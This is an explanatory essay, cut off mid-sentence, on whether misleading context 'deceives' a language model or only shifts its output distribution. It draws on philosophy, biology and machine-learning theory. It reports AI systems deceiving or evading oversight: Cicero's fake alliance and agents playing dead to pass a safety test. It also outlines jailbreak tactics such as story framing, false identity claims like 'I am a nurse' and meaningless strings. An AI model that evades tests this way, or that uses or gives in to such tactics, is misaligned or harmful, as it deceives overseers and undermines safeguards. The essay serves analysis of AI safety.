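# Deception or distributional shift: how to describe what a changed context does to a language model

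## What happens when a language model's context changes?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Giving a model different text can change its output without altering the model itself, and sometimes the new text elicits an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Some observers then say that somebody deceived the model, while others say that different input produced different probabilities, as it always does. Both descriptions depend on what the model computes.

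### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "understand", which might be split into "un", "der" and "stand". Tokens are usually chosen by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, giving "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", which is replaced with e, giving "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three to five. On large collections of internet text, the same procedure gives a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

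The context is all the text a model takes as input when it produces the next token, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. Every model in commercial use has a maximum context length, called the context window, and text outside the window has no effect on the prediction. Baptista and colleagues report a window of 4,096 tokens (several pages) for one version of Meta's Llama 2 and up to 128,000 for some later Llama models.

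Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, reserves the term "large language model" for something quite narrow. In the strict sense, writes Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, it is a function whose input is a sequence of tokens and whose output is a probability distribution over the next token. A chatbot is a larger system built around that function. Write $c$ for the context, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of a possible continuation, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. The probability of the whole continuation is then a product:

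$$P_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the context and the earlier tokens of the continuation. In a hypothetical example, the context is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and the model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.9 and "Armstrong" a probability of 0.99 after "Neil". The probability of "Neil Armstrong" is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. The probabilities of all possible continuations together make up the output distribution for that context.

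The product rule holds for any probability distribution over sequences, but using the same parameters $\theta$ in every factor is specific to these models. Baptista and colleagues point out that fitting separate parameters for each context length would take too much data and storage, and that people express similar ideas in sentences of different lengths. The model's weights therefore stay the same when the context changes.

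A surrounding program generates text by running the model in a loop. It picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The program may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same context can give different answers on different runs even though the distribution is the same, so a changed answer is not by itself evidence of a changed distribution. The model's earlier words also become part of the context for its later ones. "Reasoning" models make heavy use of this by first producing intermediate steps, which the answer then depends on.

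### The same weights after two contexts

Imagine a context that consists of a plain question about the capital of Australia, followed by the opening of an answer: "The capital of Australia is". Now imagine a second context, the first chapters of a novel. In the novel's world the federal parliament never left Melbourne, where it really did sit until 1927, and Canberra is still sheep pasture. A teacher asks the class for the capital, a girl stands up, and the page breaks off in the middle of her sentence: "The capital of Australia is". The last five words are the same in both contexts. The next-word probabilities might look like this (again with invented numbers):

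| Next word | After the plain question | At that point in the novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.06 |

This is an output shift, a change in the output distribution that occurs when the context changes and the weights stay fixed. Machine-learning researchers more often use "distributional shift" for something different, a mismatch between the inputs in training and those in use. An output shift like this one lasts only as long as the novel remains in the context. If we delete the chapters and ask the plain question again, the probabilities return to those in the first column.

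This happens because the training data contain both reference works and novels, and a good predictor of such text has to continue different kinds of document differently. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes one statistical picture of this, in which each document has its own hidden context that determines which words are likely to follow which. In that picture, the chapters about Melbourne are evidence about what kind of document this is.

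An earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), compares two prompts. A model completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". A human reader takes the first answer as a fact about the world and the second as a fact about Tolkien's fiction. Shanahan argues that this distinction does not appear in what the model does, which in both cases is to generate likely words. That claim about the model's internals is contested, and researchers can test parts of it by measurement. Both sides accept the weaker claim that the same operation produces both answers.

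Developers also use output shifts to get ordinary work out of a model. Shanahan describes a question-answering program whose developer places a hidden passage before whatever the user types. The passage introduces a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent and includes a couple of sample questions with correct answers. A question followed immediately by its answer may not be very likely text on its own, but the passage makes the text resemble a script, where an answer would normally come next. A few examples can even establish a pattern that exists nowhere else. If the context shows "brink, brank" leading to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" leading to "spluffy", the likely continuation of "crick, crack" is "cruck".

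### How the context reaches the prediction

Since the weights are the same in both columns of the table, the difference has to arise while the model is computing. Each token enters as a list of numbers, a vector, and passes through a stack of layers that transform it. The numbers that the model computes along the way, for this particular context, are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, a design in which the layers contain a step called attention, and attention is what moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position the model scores how relevant every earlier position is, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds to the current position a blend of information from the earlier ones, weighted by those shares. In symbols, with $h_i$ for the activations at position $i$, $a_{ij}$ for the share that position $j$ receives,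 and $V$ for a matrix of fixed weights, the core of the step is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} V h_j .$$

The sum includes position $i$ itself, and real models run many such steps in parallel within a layer. At the word "is" in the girl's line in the novel, attention can bring forward information from "Melbourne" and "parliament" several pages back. The plain question contains no such information. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

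Researchers can therefore look for a context's effects in the model's activations. Activations contain internal representations, which are patterns that carry information about some property of the input. These patterns form during training rather than being written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine them into faces and objects. In a language model, the property might be the language of the text, whether a statement is true, or whether a request is harmful.

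Researchers look for a representation with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations. Suppose the property is whether a passage is fiction. A researcher runs the model on a thousand passages, half from novels and half from reference works, and records the activations $h$ for each. The researcher then fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

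comes out near 1 for the novels and near 0 for the rest, and tests the result on passages that played no part in the fitting. Success shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. It doesn't show that the information concerns fiction as such, because the probe may have latched onto quotation marks or past-tense verbs. Nor does it show that the model makes any use of what the probe found.

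Steering tests whether the model uses the property. While the model is running, the researcher adds to its activations $h$ a multiple of a vector $v$ that seems to represent the property, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. This vector is often the average activations on one group of texts minus the average on another. The context and the weights don't change. If the plain question about Australia now gets an answer that belongs in a novel, $v$ has a causal effect on behaviour. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model's output, so careful researchers compare $v$ with random vectors of the same size.

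### How a text predictor comes to refuse

Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may follow a question with three more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further. Unlike a change of context, this further training changes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen datasets, such as examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match human preferences and penalise those that don't. As part of this training, they reward the model for declining some requests, such as those for instructions for building a weapon. Afterwards, when the context contains such a request, the model gives a high probability to a reply that declines it.

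Shanahan illustrates the effect of human feedback with Boris Frump, a made-up politician whom half the public adores and half detests. Before feedback, a model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude insult. If the people who rate its answers favour neutrality, the later model completes the sentence with "a well-known politician". Shanahan concludes that the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". "Slightly" is no longer accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and one of the training techniques rewards a model for correct answers in mathematics and code, whether or not people write that way. Formally, though, the trained assistant is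 still a function from a context to a distribution over tokens.

Refusal is also represented in the activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and computes a direction in activation space for each. The directions differ, but those for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of the directions produces much the same trade-off, in which the model refuses more of the requests it should refuse but also more harmless ones. Removing directions leaves other components of refusal in place. The common phrase "the refusal direction" is thus a simplification, though steering does confirm that these representations affect what the model does.

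A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Official definitions place more emphasis on the attacker's purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user intended to get around restrictions on outputs, such as refusal behaviour. These restrictions can include a filter, separate from the model, that blocks certain inputs and outputs. An attacker may get past the filter without changing how the model responds to the request.

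A user may try to jailbreak a model by rephrasing a request, breaking it into smaller steps, setting it inside a story, or attaching a false claim about who is asking. The false claim puts a falsehood in the context, but a rephrased request may not. Safety training has made jailbreaks harder, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have a roughly 7 percent chance of success, but they probably aren't, because an attacker can learn from a failure. Even so, refusal is a matter of probability, and a user who repeats one prompt until the model gives a rare compliant answer has not shifted the distribution.

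### Two ways of saying what happened

Suppose a model refuses a request. The user then puts the same request into different surrounding text, and the model is now likely to comply. One observer says the model was tricked, while another says its distribution shifted.

Both descriptions are familiar. A trade-press headline, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, uses the language of deception. NIST's definition of adversarial machine learning, attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems, is closer to the language of distributional shift. Shanahan gives a similar example without an attacker, in which people say that ChatGPT "thinks" somebody wrote a certain paper but could instead say that its "weights predispose it to emit the string XYZ when prompted with the string ABC". Shanahan finds "thinks" natural and useful in loose talk, but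 doubts that a simple chatbot has beliefs in the full sense of the word.

The two observers can agree on every probability, before and after the context changes. Saying that the model was "tricked" also implies, on most accounts of deception, that it took something false to be true and complied for that reason. The second observer may deny this, or may only think that nobody has shown it.

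## What does it take to be deceived?

Nearly all philosophical debate about deception concerns people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008, last substantially revised by James Edwin Mahon in 2015) starts with the dictionary definition, that to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. This is too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. Under the narrower traditional definition, to deceive is "to intentionally cause to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

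### Lying can fail, deceiving can't

In everyday speech "lie" and "deceive" overlap, but a person can lie without deceiving anyone. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that this person believe it. If Sophie tells Nicole that she didn't get any homework today, and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. A lie doesn't even have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is with his cousins. By chance the comrade is in the cemetery, and they arrest him there. Pablo lied to them without deceiving them about where the man was. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers even deny that lying requires an intention to deceive.

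"Deceive", on the other hand, is a success verb. Someone who tries to deceive and produces no false belief has only made an attempt.

Lying and deceiving also differ in who they can be done to. A liar must believe he is addressing a person who can understand the statement and form beliefs based on it. Mahon concludes that we can't lie to anything we take to be a non-person, such as a goldfish, a dog or a robot. We can lie through a machine, though, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. So a user who types a falsehood to a chatbot he regards as a mere program isn't lying to the chatbot, though he may be lying to the company that runs it. He might still deceive the chatbot, because the traditional definition of deceiving covers anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. Whether it covers language models is disputed.

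### Four conditions

The traditional definition, with one addition that many philosophers make to it, breaks down into four conditions for deception:

1. Someone conveys a falsehood.
2. The recipient takes it as true.
3. The recipient does so because of what the other person conveyed.
4. On most accounts, the other person intends this.

What people convey can differ from what they say. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. A person can also convey a falsehood without words, for instance by packing a bag as though for a holiday to catch a thief.

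"Deceive" is a success verb, so the recipient must take the falsehood as true. Some philosophers would also count cases that produce no false belief as deception, such as hiding part of a newspaper so that somebody never learns of an earthquake. Mahon finds it more natural to call this person ignorant. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from wrongly thinking that it is Riga.

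The added requirement that the belief arise from what the other person conveyed excludes some strange cases. Suppose Andrew intentionally makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on Ben's brain or drugging him. Many would deny that Andrew deceived him. But if Andrew writes a book that purports to prove the existence of vampires, and the book convinces Ben, Andrew has deceived him. Mahon's own definition therefore requires the other person to believe the falsehood on the basis of evidence that the deceiver brought about. On a strict reading, giving Ben a book about vampires that somebody else wrote isn't enough.

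Intention is the condition that philosophers most often drop. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers call this inadvertent deception, while others say that Steffi only misled him. Philosophers also disagree about what a deceiver must believe. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her, even though he didn't believe he was telling her something false.

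### Five ways past a guard

Suppose a warehouse guard has instructions to admit nobody after six o'clock. On five evenings, a woman arrives at eight and he opens the gate.

| What happens | What the guard believes | Which condition fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She tells him that she is a fire inspector, which she isn't | That she is a fire inspector | None |
| She puts a drug in his coffee that makes him agreeable | Nothing false | She conveys no falsehood |
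| His manager telephones and orders him to let her in | That his manager wants the gate open | Nobody conveys a falsehood |
| She tells him that a colleague has collapsed inside and that she is a doctor, both of which are true | That his colleague needs a doctor | She conveys no falsehood |
| The staff put on a play at the gate, in which he plays a guard and she plays a bogus inspector | That she is a colleague speaking her lines | He hears a falsehood but doesn't take it as true |

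Only the first case is clearly deception, but small changes would bring most of the others closer to it. The order might be a forgery. The doctor might choose which truths to tell so that the guard draws a false conclusion. The play might be a pretext, with the woman's accomplices waiting for a real gate to open. In that case they have deceived the guard about what is going on around him, but he still doesn't believe that the woman is an inspector.

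The drug case is harder to turn into deception. Even if the drug convinced the guard that the woman was a fire inspector, his belief would not rest on any evidence. The closest equivalent in a language model is steering, which bypasses the context. A jailbreak works through the context, as the false story does, but so do the order, the true reasons and the play.

A camera across the street would record the same thing on all five evenings, so we couldn't use the footage to tell them apart. A record of a model's outputs before and after a change of context has the same limitation.

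### Fireflies and functional deception

Biologists can't use a definition of deception that requires intentions, because they want to say that fireflies deceive one another. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes that *Photinus* females use to attract mates. When a *Photinus* male approaches, the *Photuris* female eats him.

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, propose a definition that fits such cases. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. Here Y is the flash and X is the presence of a *Photinus* female. "Y means X" is shorthand for two observable facts: signallers usually produce Y when X is the case, and receivers respond to Y in a way that suits X. Most of this comes from an earlier definition that couldn't distinguish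 a deceptive alarm call from a mistaken one, so Searcy and Nowicki added the benefit to the signaller to exclude mistakes. Mental states are "largely irrelevant" for their purposes, because a false alarm has the same harms and benefits with or without them. Biologists call this functional deception because it is defined by what a misleading signal does for its sender.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the idea a mathematical form, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reconstruct. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ is

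$$I(m, q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)} .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a *Photinus* female being at a given spot in the meadow is 0.05, and that it rises to 0.8 when the right flash comes from there. The flash then carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information in favour of a female. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true, so when the flash comes from a *Photuris*, those 4 bits are misinformation. Skyrms calls the signal deceptive if signals of this type also systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver, compared with what each would get if the receiver made its best response given the facts.

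Critics object that Skyrms's conditions class too many cases as deception. McWhirter, for example, considers a population whose members all use one signal for two situations. Monkeys might give the same call for eagles and for snakes, each of which is nearby 10 percent of the time. After a call, the probability that an eagle is nearby is 50 percent, and so is the probability that a snake is. When there is an eagle, the call raises the probability of a snake by about 2.3 bits, so it carries misinformation. The other monkeys respond with a compromise that works tolerably against both predators but isn't the best defence against either. If the caller does slightly better when they choose the compromise than when they choose the best defence against eagles, the case satisfies all of Skyrms's conditions. Yet all the monkeys use the call this way and have learned to respond accordingly, so it seems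 wrong to say that any of them is deceiving the others.

Artiga and Paternotte think that defining deception by costs and benefits also excludes too much. People tell white lies that help the hearer, and sometimes lies that hurt the liar. Artiga and Paternotte instead use functions, where the function of something is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts make a thumping noise and pump blood, but they exist because they pump blood. On their account, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in another organism and actually causes one. This covers the firefly, where the function comes from natural selection, and Bill Clinton's denial of an affair, where it comes from his intention. A monkey's mistaken alarm call isn't deceptive, because alarm calls exist to give accurate warnings.

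This account is also broad enough to include camouflage, which involves no signal, and perhaps some parasites. Parasites of the genus *Microphallus* make their hosts, small crustaceans called amphipods, swim at the surface instead of the bottom, which makes them easier prey for the parasite's next host. If the change involves a false representation in the amphipod, the case is like that of the drugged guard, and Artiga and Paternotte concede in a footnote that a full theory might have to deal with it. *Deception as Mimicry*, which later refines the functional theory, partly attributes the difficulty of defining deception to game theorists' focus on signals.

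### Definitions written for AI

Researchers who write about AI and deception mostly worry about systems that deceive people. Since it is controversial whether these systems have beliefs or intentions, the researchers have adopted definitions that require less of the deceiver. When a person misleads a model, the person has ordinary human intentions, but it is unclear whether the model has a false belief. Applying these definitions to a misled model is therefore an inference, which the researchers mostly don't draw themselves.

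*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. Its examples include Cicero, a game-playing system from Meta that set up a fake alliance with another player to leave that player open to attack. The definition requires little of the deceiver, but the recipient must have false beliefs. If models have no beliefs, nobody can deceive them in this sense, and even if they do, a trick that works once isn't systematic. In another of the survey's examples, AI agents learned to play dead to avoid detection by a safety test meant to eliminate variants that replicated too fast. The test presumably had no beliefs, but the people who relied on it did. Similarly, someone who feeds a falsehood to a model may deceive the people who rely on its answers, whether or not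 the model is deceived.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception without reference to the deceiver's mental states, because a system that persuades voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever its mental states. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to lead its human addressees away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. A true but misleading statement can therefore be deceptive, and an honest mistake can be too. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to counting honest mistakes as deception. A model might learn from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji, and represent this claim as true. If it then repeats the claim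 to a user, it seems to be mistaken rather than deceiving anyone, but Tarsney's definition counts the statement as deceptive.

If we extend Tarsney's definition to cases where a model is the addressee, we can easily create the semi-ideal conditions by putting the missing information into the context and letting the model reason at length before it answers. But this creates a second context, and whatever the model outputs there is the product of another output shift. A person who learns the facts and changes her mind can disown her earlier belief. With a model, we need some reason to treat the answer in the fuller context as what it would endorse, and the answer in the other context as a departure from that.

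Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer a functional definition of deception for agents in games, which they model as diagrams of decisions and the causal links between them. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S doesn't believe the proposition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a war game. Country S knows whether it is strong or weak, while country T sees only whether S defends or retreats, and attacks if S retreats. S therefore defends even when it is weak, and T doesn't attack. The definition treats both intention and belief purely as matters of behaviour. S intends to prevent the attack because, if T were never going to attack, S would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. An agent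 believes, or "accepts", a proposition if it acts as if it were certain that the proposition is true. T accepts that S is strong when it leaves a weak S alone.

A language model could take T's place without any change to the definition. But acceptance may be too easy to satisfy. A defence lawyer can act throughout a trial as if she were certain of her client's innocence while privately doubting it, and the guard treats the woman as an inspector during the play. We can tell the guard isn't deceived because, outside the play, he wouldn't show her the fire exits or sign her report. So for a model, it matters which decisions we look at, because it may act as if something were true in one kind of output but not in another.

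Thormann returns to internal states but requires little of them. A generalised belief, or g-belief, that $p$ and a g-desire for $q$ are states that together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about $q$ if $p$ is true. They must also be able to vary separately, so that a different g-belief with the same g-desire leads to different behaviour, and vice versa. The simplest example is a thermostat, which has one state that tracks the room's temperature and another that holds the target, and turns on the heating when the temperature is below the target. A g-belief doesn't require a mind, but the state must exist because it was useful in training or selection, or because a designer intended it. G-beliefs can still be false. For example, a model trained to please its users might acquire a useful g-belief that every user's idea is brilliant.

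An entity then strategically deceives another agent if it behaves in a way that causes the agent to g-believe a falsehood, g-believes that this is a falsehood, and behaves this way because it g-desires the agent's error and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it. Thormann deliberately defines the recipient's side in terms of g-beliefs so that one AI system can deceive another, which makes the bar for a recipient very low. If a thermostat counts as an agent, you can deceive it by closing a warm hand around its sensor so that the heating goes off. The definition separates the question of whether a model can be deceived from the question of whether it has a mind, though some readers will take the low bar as a reason to reject it.

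### A model reads a false timetable

Suppose someone falsifies a railway timetable on a web page so that the last train appears to leave at 23:40 instead of 22:10. A model with the page in its context tells a traveller that the last train is at 23:40. The model's output distribution has shifted. The accounts differ on what we would have to find before calling the model deceived, and for most of them the right-hand column is again an inference.

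| Account | What they would need to find |
| --- | --- |
| Traditional definition | A belief that the train leaves at 23:40, which the model holds on the evidence of the page, and a forger who intended it |
| Searcy and Nowicki | That the model responded as would be appropriate if the page were accurate, and that the forger benefited |
| Skyrms | The same benefit, misinformation in the page, and some sense in which the model did worse by its own standards |
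| Artiga and Paternotte | A state in the model that is wrong about the train, which the forgery had the function of causing |
| Park and colleagues | A false belief, as part of a systematic pattern |
| Tarsney | That the model would endorse a different time if it had all the relevant information and could reason about it |
| Ward and colleagues | That the model acts as if it were certain of 23:40, and that the forger intentionally caused this and didn't believe it |
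| Thormann | An internal state that stands for the departure time and guides behaviour differently as the model's goals differ |

Some of these findings require only the model's outputs. To test for acceptance, a researcher could ask the model to plan an evening in town, advise on whether to book a taxi, and work out when the station can close. A model that accepts the false time would rely on it in all three tasks. To find a g-belief, a researcher would look inside the model, for example with a probe for the departure time. They would then use steering to alter what the probe found and check whether the plan, the advice and the closing time all changed to match.

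Skyrms's account has its own difficulty, because it needs a payoff for the receiver. A firefly that flies towards a predator loses its life, but it isn't obvious what a model loses by giving the wrong time. The payoff could be the model's score under the training objective, or how well its answer serves its developer's aims. These can differ, for example if training rewarded answers that matched the documents in the context, whether or not the documents were accurate.

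It is also unclear which internal states should count as being wrong about the train. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the general version of this problem for cases where the model is the deceiver. Nobody has yet settled how intentional descriptions such as "deception" relate to the algorithms that researchers find inside a model. If the output distribution counts as a state about the world, then on Artiga and Paternotte's account almost any text designed to make a model output a falsehood will deceive it, including an openly fictional story written for that purpose.

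A useful control is to put the same departure time in a novel. A character runs for the last train at 23:40, and the model keeps to that time as it continues the story. The researcher then asks, outside the story, whether a real traveller at the same station should book a taxi. A model that treats the time as part of the fiction should answer from other information, whereas after the forged page it should answer from the page. If a test gives the same result for the page and the novel, it has detected only that "23:40" became a likely output.

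## What does "distributional shift" mean here?

Someone who doubts that the forged timetable deceived the model can say instead that the model's output distribution shifted. In machine learning, though, "distributional shift" usually means that the inputs differ from the training data. Confusing the two senses makes it seem that a changed output must come from an unusual input, when the input may be ordinary.

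### A new input or a new mix of inputs

An output shift is a difference between $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $p_\theta(y \mid x')$, the probabilities that one model assigns to an output $y$ given two inputs, $x$ and $x'$.

A training-deployment shift is a difference between two populations of inputs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call it "dataset shift" and define it as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs in training and that in deployment. They wanted a single name because other researchers had used many, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points".

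The kind that researchers have probably studied most is covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the correct output for each input stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used to label cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training set had no cartoons. The chapter also describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men, which took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age or hormone levels, but that would have been little use with real patients.

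In an output shift, the model's probability of each output given an input stays fixed, whether or not the model is accurate, while in covariate shift, the probability that each answer is correct given an input stays fixed. The danger in covariate shift is that the model never learned the correct answers for the new inputs.

Either kind of shift can occur without the other. Suppose the words "I am a nurse" appear in one in every thousand conversations, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, both in a model's training data and in deployment. A user who types the words falsely may well change the model's output, but there is no training-deployment shift, because the words are as common as they were in training. Conversely, suppose the share of questions about football triples after a World Cup final. The mix of inputs has changed, but the model's output distribution for any particular question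 is the same as before.

People also call a single input "out of distribution". This means only that such an input would have been very improbable in training, since one input can't have a different distribution from the training data.

### "I am a nurse"

Imagine a chatbot whose developers want it to answer a certain question about drug doses when a nurse asks, but usually not when anybody else does. Suppose that 10 percent of the people who ask are nurses, and that the model's estimate matches this. The words "I am a nurse" appear in the messages of 60 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after those words should be

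$$P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{words}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.15} = 0.4 .$$

Suppose also that the model would answer 90 percent of the time if it were certain that the user was a nurse, and 10 percent of the time if it were certain that the user was not. Without the words, the chance of an answer is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. With them, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42 percent.

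A standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Here, with only two outcomes (the model answers or it doesn't), the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

$$0.42 \ln \frac{0.42}{0.18} + 0.58 \ln \frac{0.58}{0.82} \approx 0.155 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

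The 18 percent figure assumes the model has no evidence about whether the user is a nurse. If the model also treated a user's silence about being a nurse as evidence, it would put the chance that the user is one at under 5 percent and would answer about 14 percent of the time. A real model may not contain a separate estimate of who is asking, but the example describes a model that behaves as though it had one.

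### Who was misled?

Alice is a nurse and Bob isn't. They send the chatbot identical messages that include the words "I am a nurse". The model receives the same $x'$ from both, so it has the same 42 percent chance of answering each of them. Its activations are also the same, so no probe could tell Alice from Bob. Bob's sentence is false because he isn't a nurse, and that fact is outside the model and its input.

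Bob can have deceived the model even if his message was identical to Alice's. If Alice and Bob each telephoned a pharmacist and used the same words in the same voice, the pharmacist might form the same belief both times, but Bob would still have deceived her, because deception always depends partly on facts outside the recipient's head. In practice, Bob's message would probably differ from Alice's. He might misspell a drug name that nurses write every day, and the model could then respond to the difference.

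A better reason to doubt that Bob deceived the model is that it assigns only a 40 percent probability to his being a nurse, so it still rates it more likely that he isn't one. That estimate is also exactly right for the users who make the claim, since out of every thousand people who ask, 60 nurses and 90 others say they are nurses. On Skyrms's measure, Bob's claim still carries 2 bits of misinformation, because it quadruples the probability of something false. But the traditional definition of deception requires a false belief, and on that definition Bob has raised his chances of an answer without clearly deceiving the model.

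Now suppose that Carol, who isn't a nurse either, adds to the question a string of characters that means nothing to human readers. The model's estimate that she is a nurse stays at 10 percent, but for some reason the string raises the probability that the model answers people who aren't nurses from 10 percent to about 37 percent. The overall chance of an answer is again 42 percent.

| What the user adds | Estimate that the user is a nurse | Chance of an answer | Divergence | Does the user convey a falsehood? |
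| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | 18% | 0 | No |
| Alice's claim | 40% | 42% | 0.155 nats | No |
| Bob's claim | 40% | 42% | 0.155 nats | Yes |
| Carol's string | 10% | 42% | 0.155 nats | No |

So we can't tell from the size of a shift whether anybody misled the model. Even a large false belief might not shift the answers. If the model answers a question for everybody, Bob could convince it completely that he was a nurse without changing its chance of answering.

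Carol's string might mean something to the model, however. Perhaps some hospital's software stamps a similar code on every message its nurses send, and the training data contained thousands of those messages. The string would then be evidence that the user is a nurse, and Carol might be conveying a falsehood by copying it. We can't reliably tell from how the string looks to a human reader, so we would have to measure how it changes the estimate in the second column.

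### When everybody claims to be a nurse

The textbook chapter has an example of what happens when people learn how a model makes its decisions. A lender finds that applicants who wear Oxfords repay their loans more often than those who wear sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon all the applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more creditworthy than before.

The same could happen to the nurse claim. Suppose word gets around, and the share of other users who type it rises from 10 to 60 percent. The claim no longer provides any evidence, and only 10 percent of the people who make it are nurses. But the model's weights haven't changed, so its estimate is still 40 percent. Out of every thousand people who ask, about 227 falsely claim to be nurses and get an answer, compared with about 38 before.

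This is a training-deployment shift, though not a covariate shift. Being a nurse leads people to type the words, not the other way round, and people who aren't nurses now type them more often. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this "concept shift" and consider it the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. They also note that shifts commonly arise where an adversary tries to beat a classifier. Bob's lie alone was only an output shift. When enough people copy him, the model's estimate becomes wrong even on average, and the developers would need to retrain the model or check people's credentials some other way.

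### A statistical theory of jailbreaking

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) defines a jailbreak entirely in terms of the output distribution. It divides a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is the wording around it. For example, "tutorial on making a cake" is a concept and "Tell me how to" is a query. An attacker can change the query but not the concept. In the theory, an output is a whole passage of text instead of a single token. For a harmful concept, some possible passages are harmful and others, including refusals, are safe.

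The theory starts with pre-training. Su and colleagues assume that the concept alone determines which passages are possible, and that the query affects only how probable each one is. They then prove a limit on how much the model's distribution differs, on average, from the true distribution when the prompt is harmful. If $\alpha$ is the share of training prompts with a harmful concept, then with high probability

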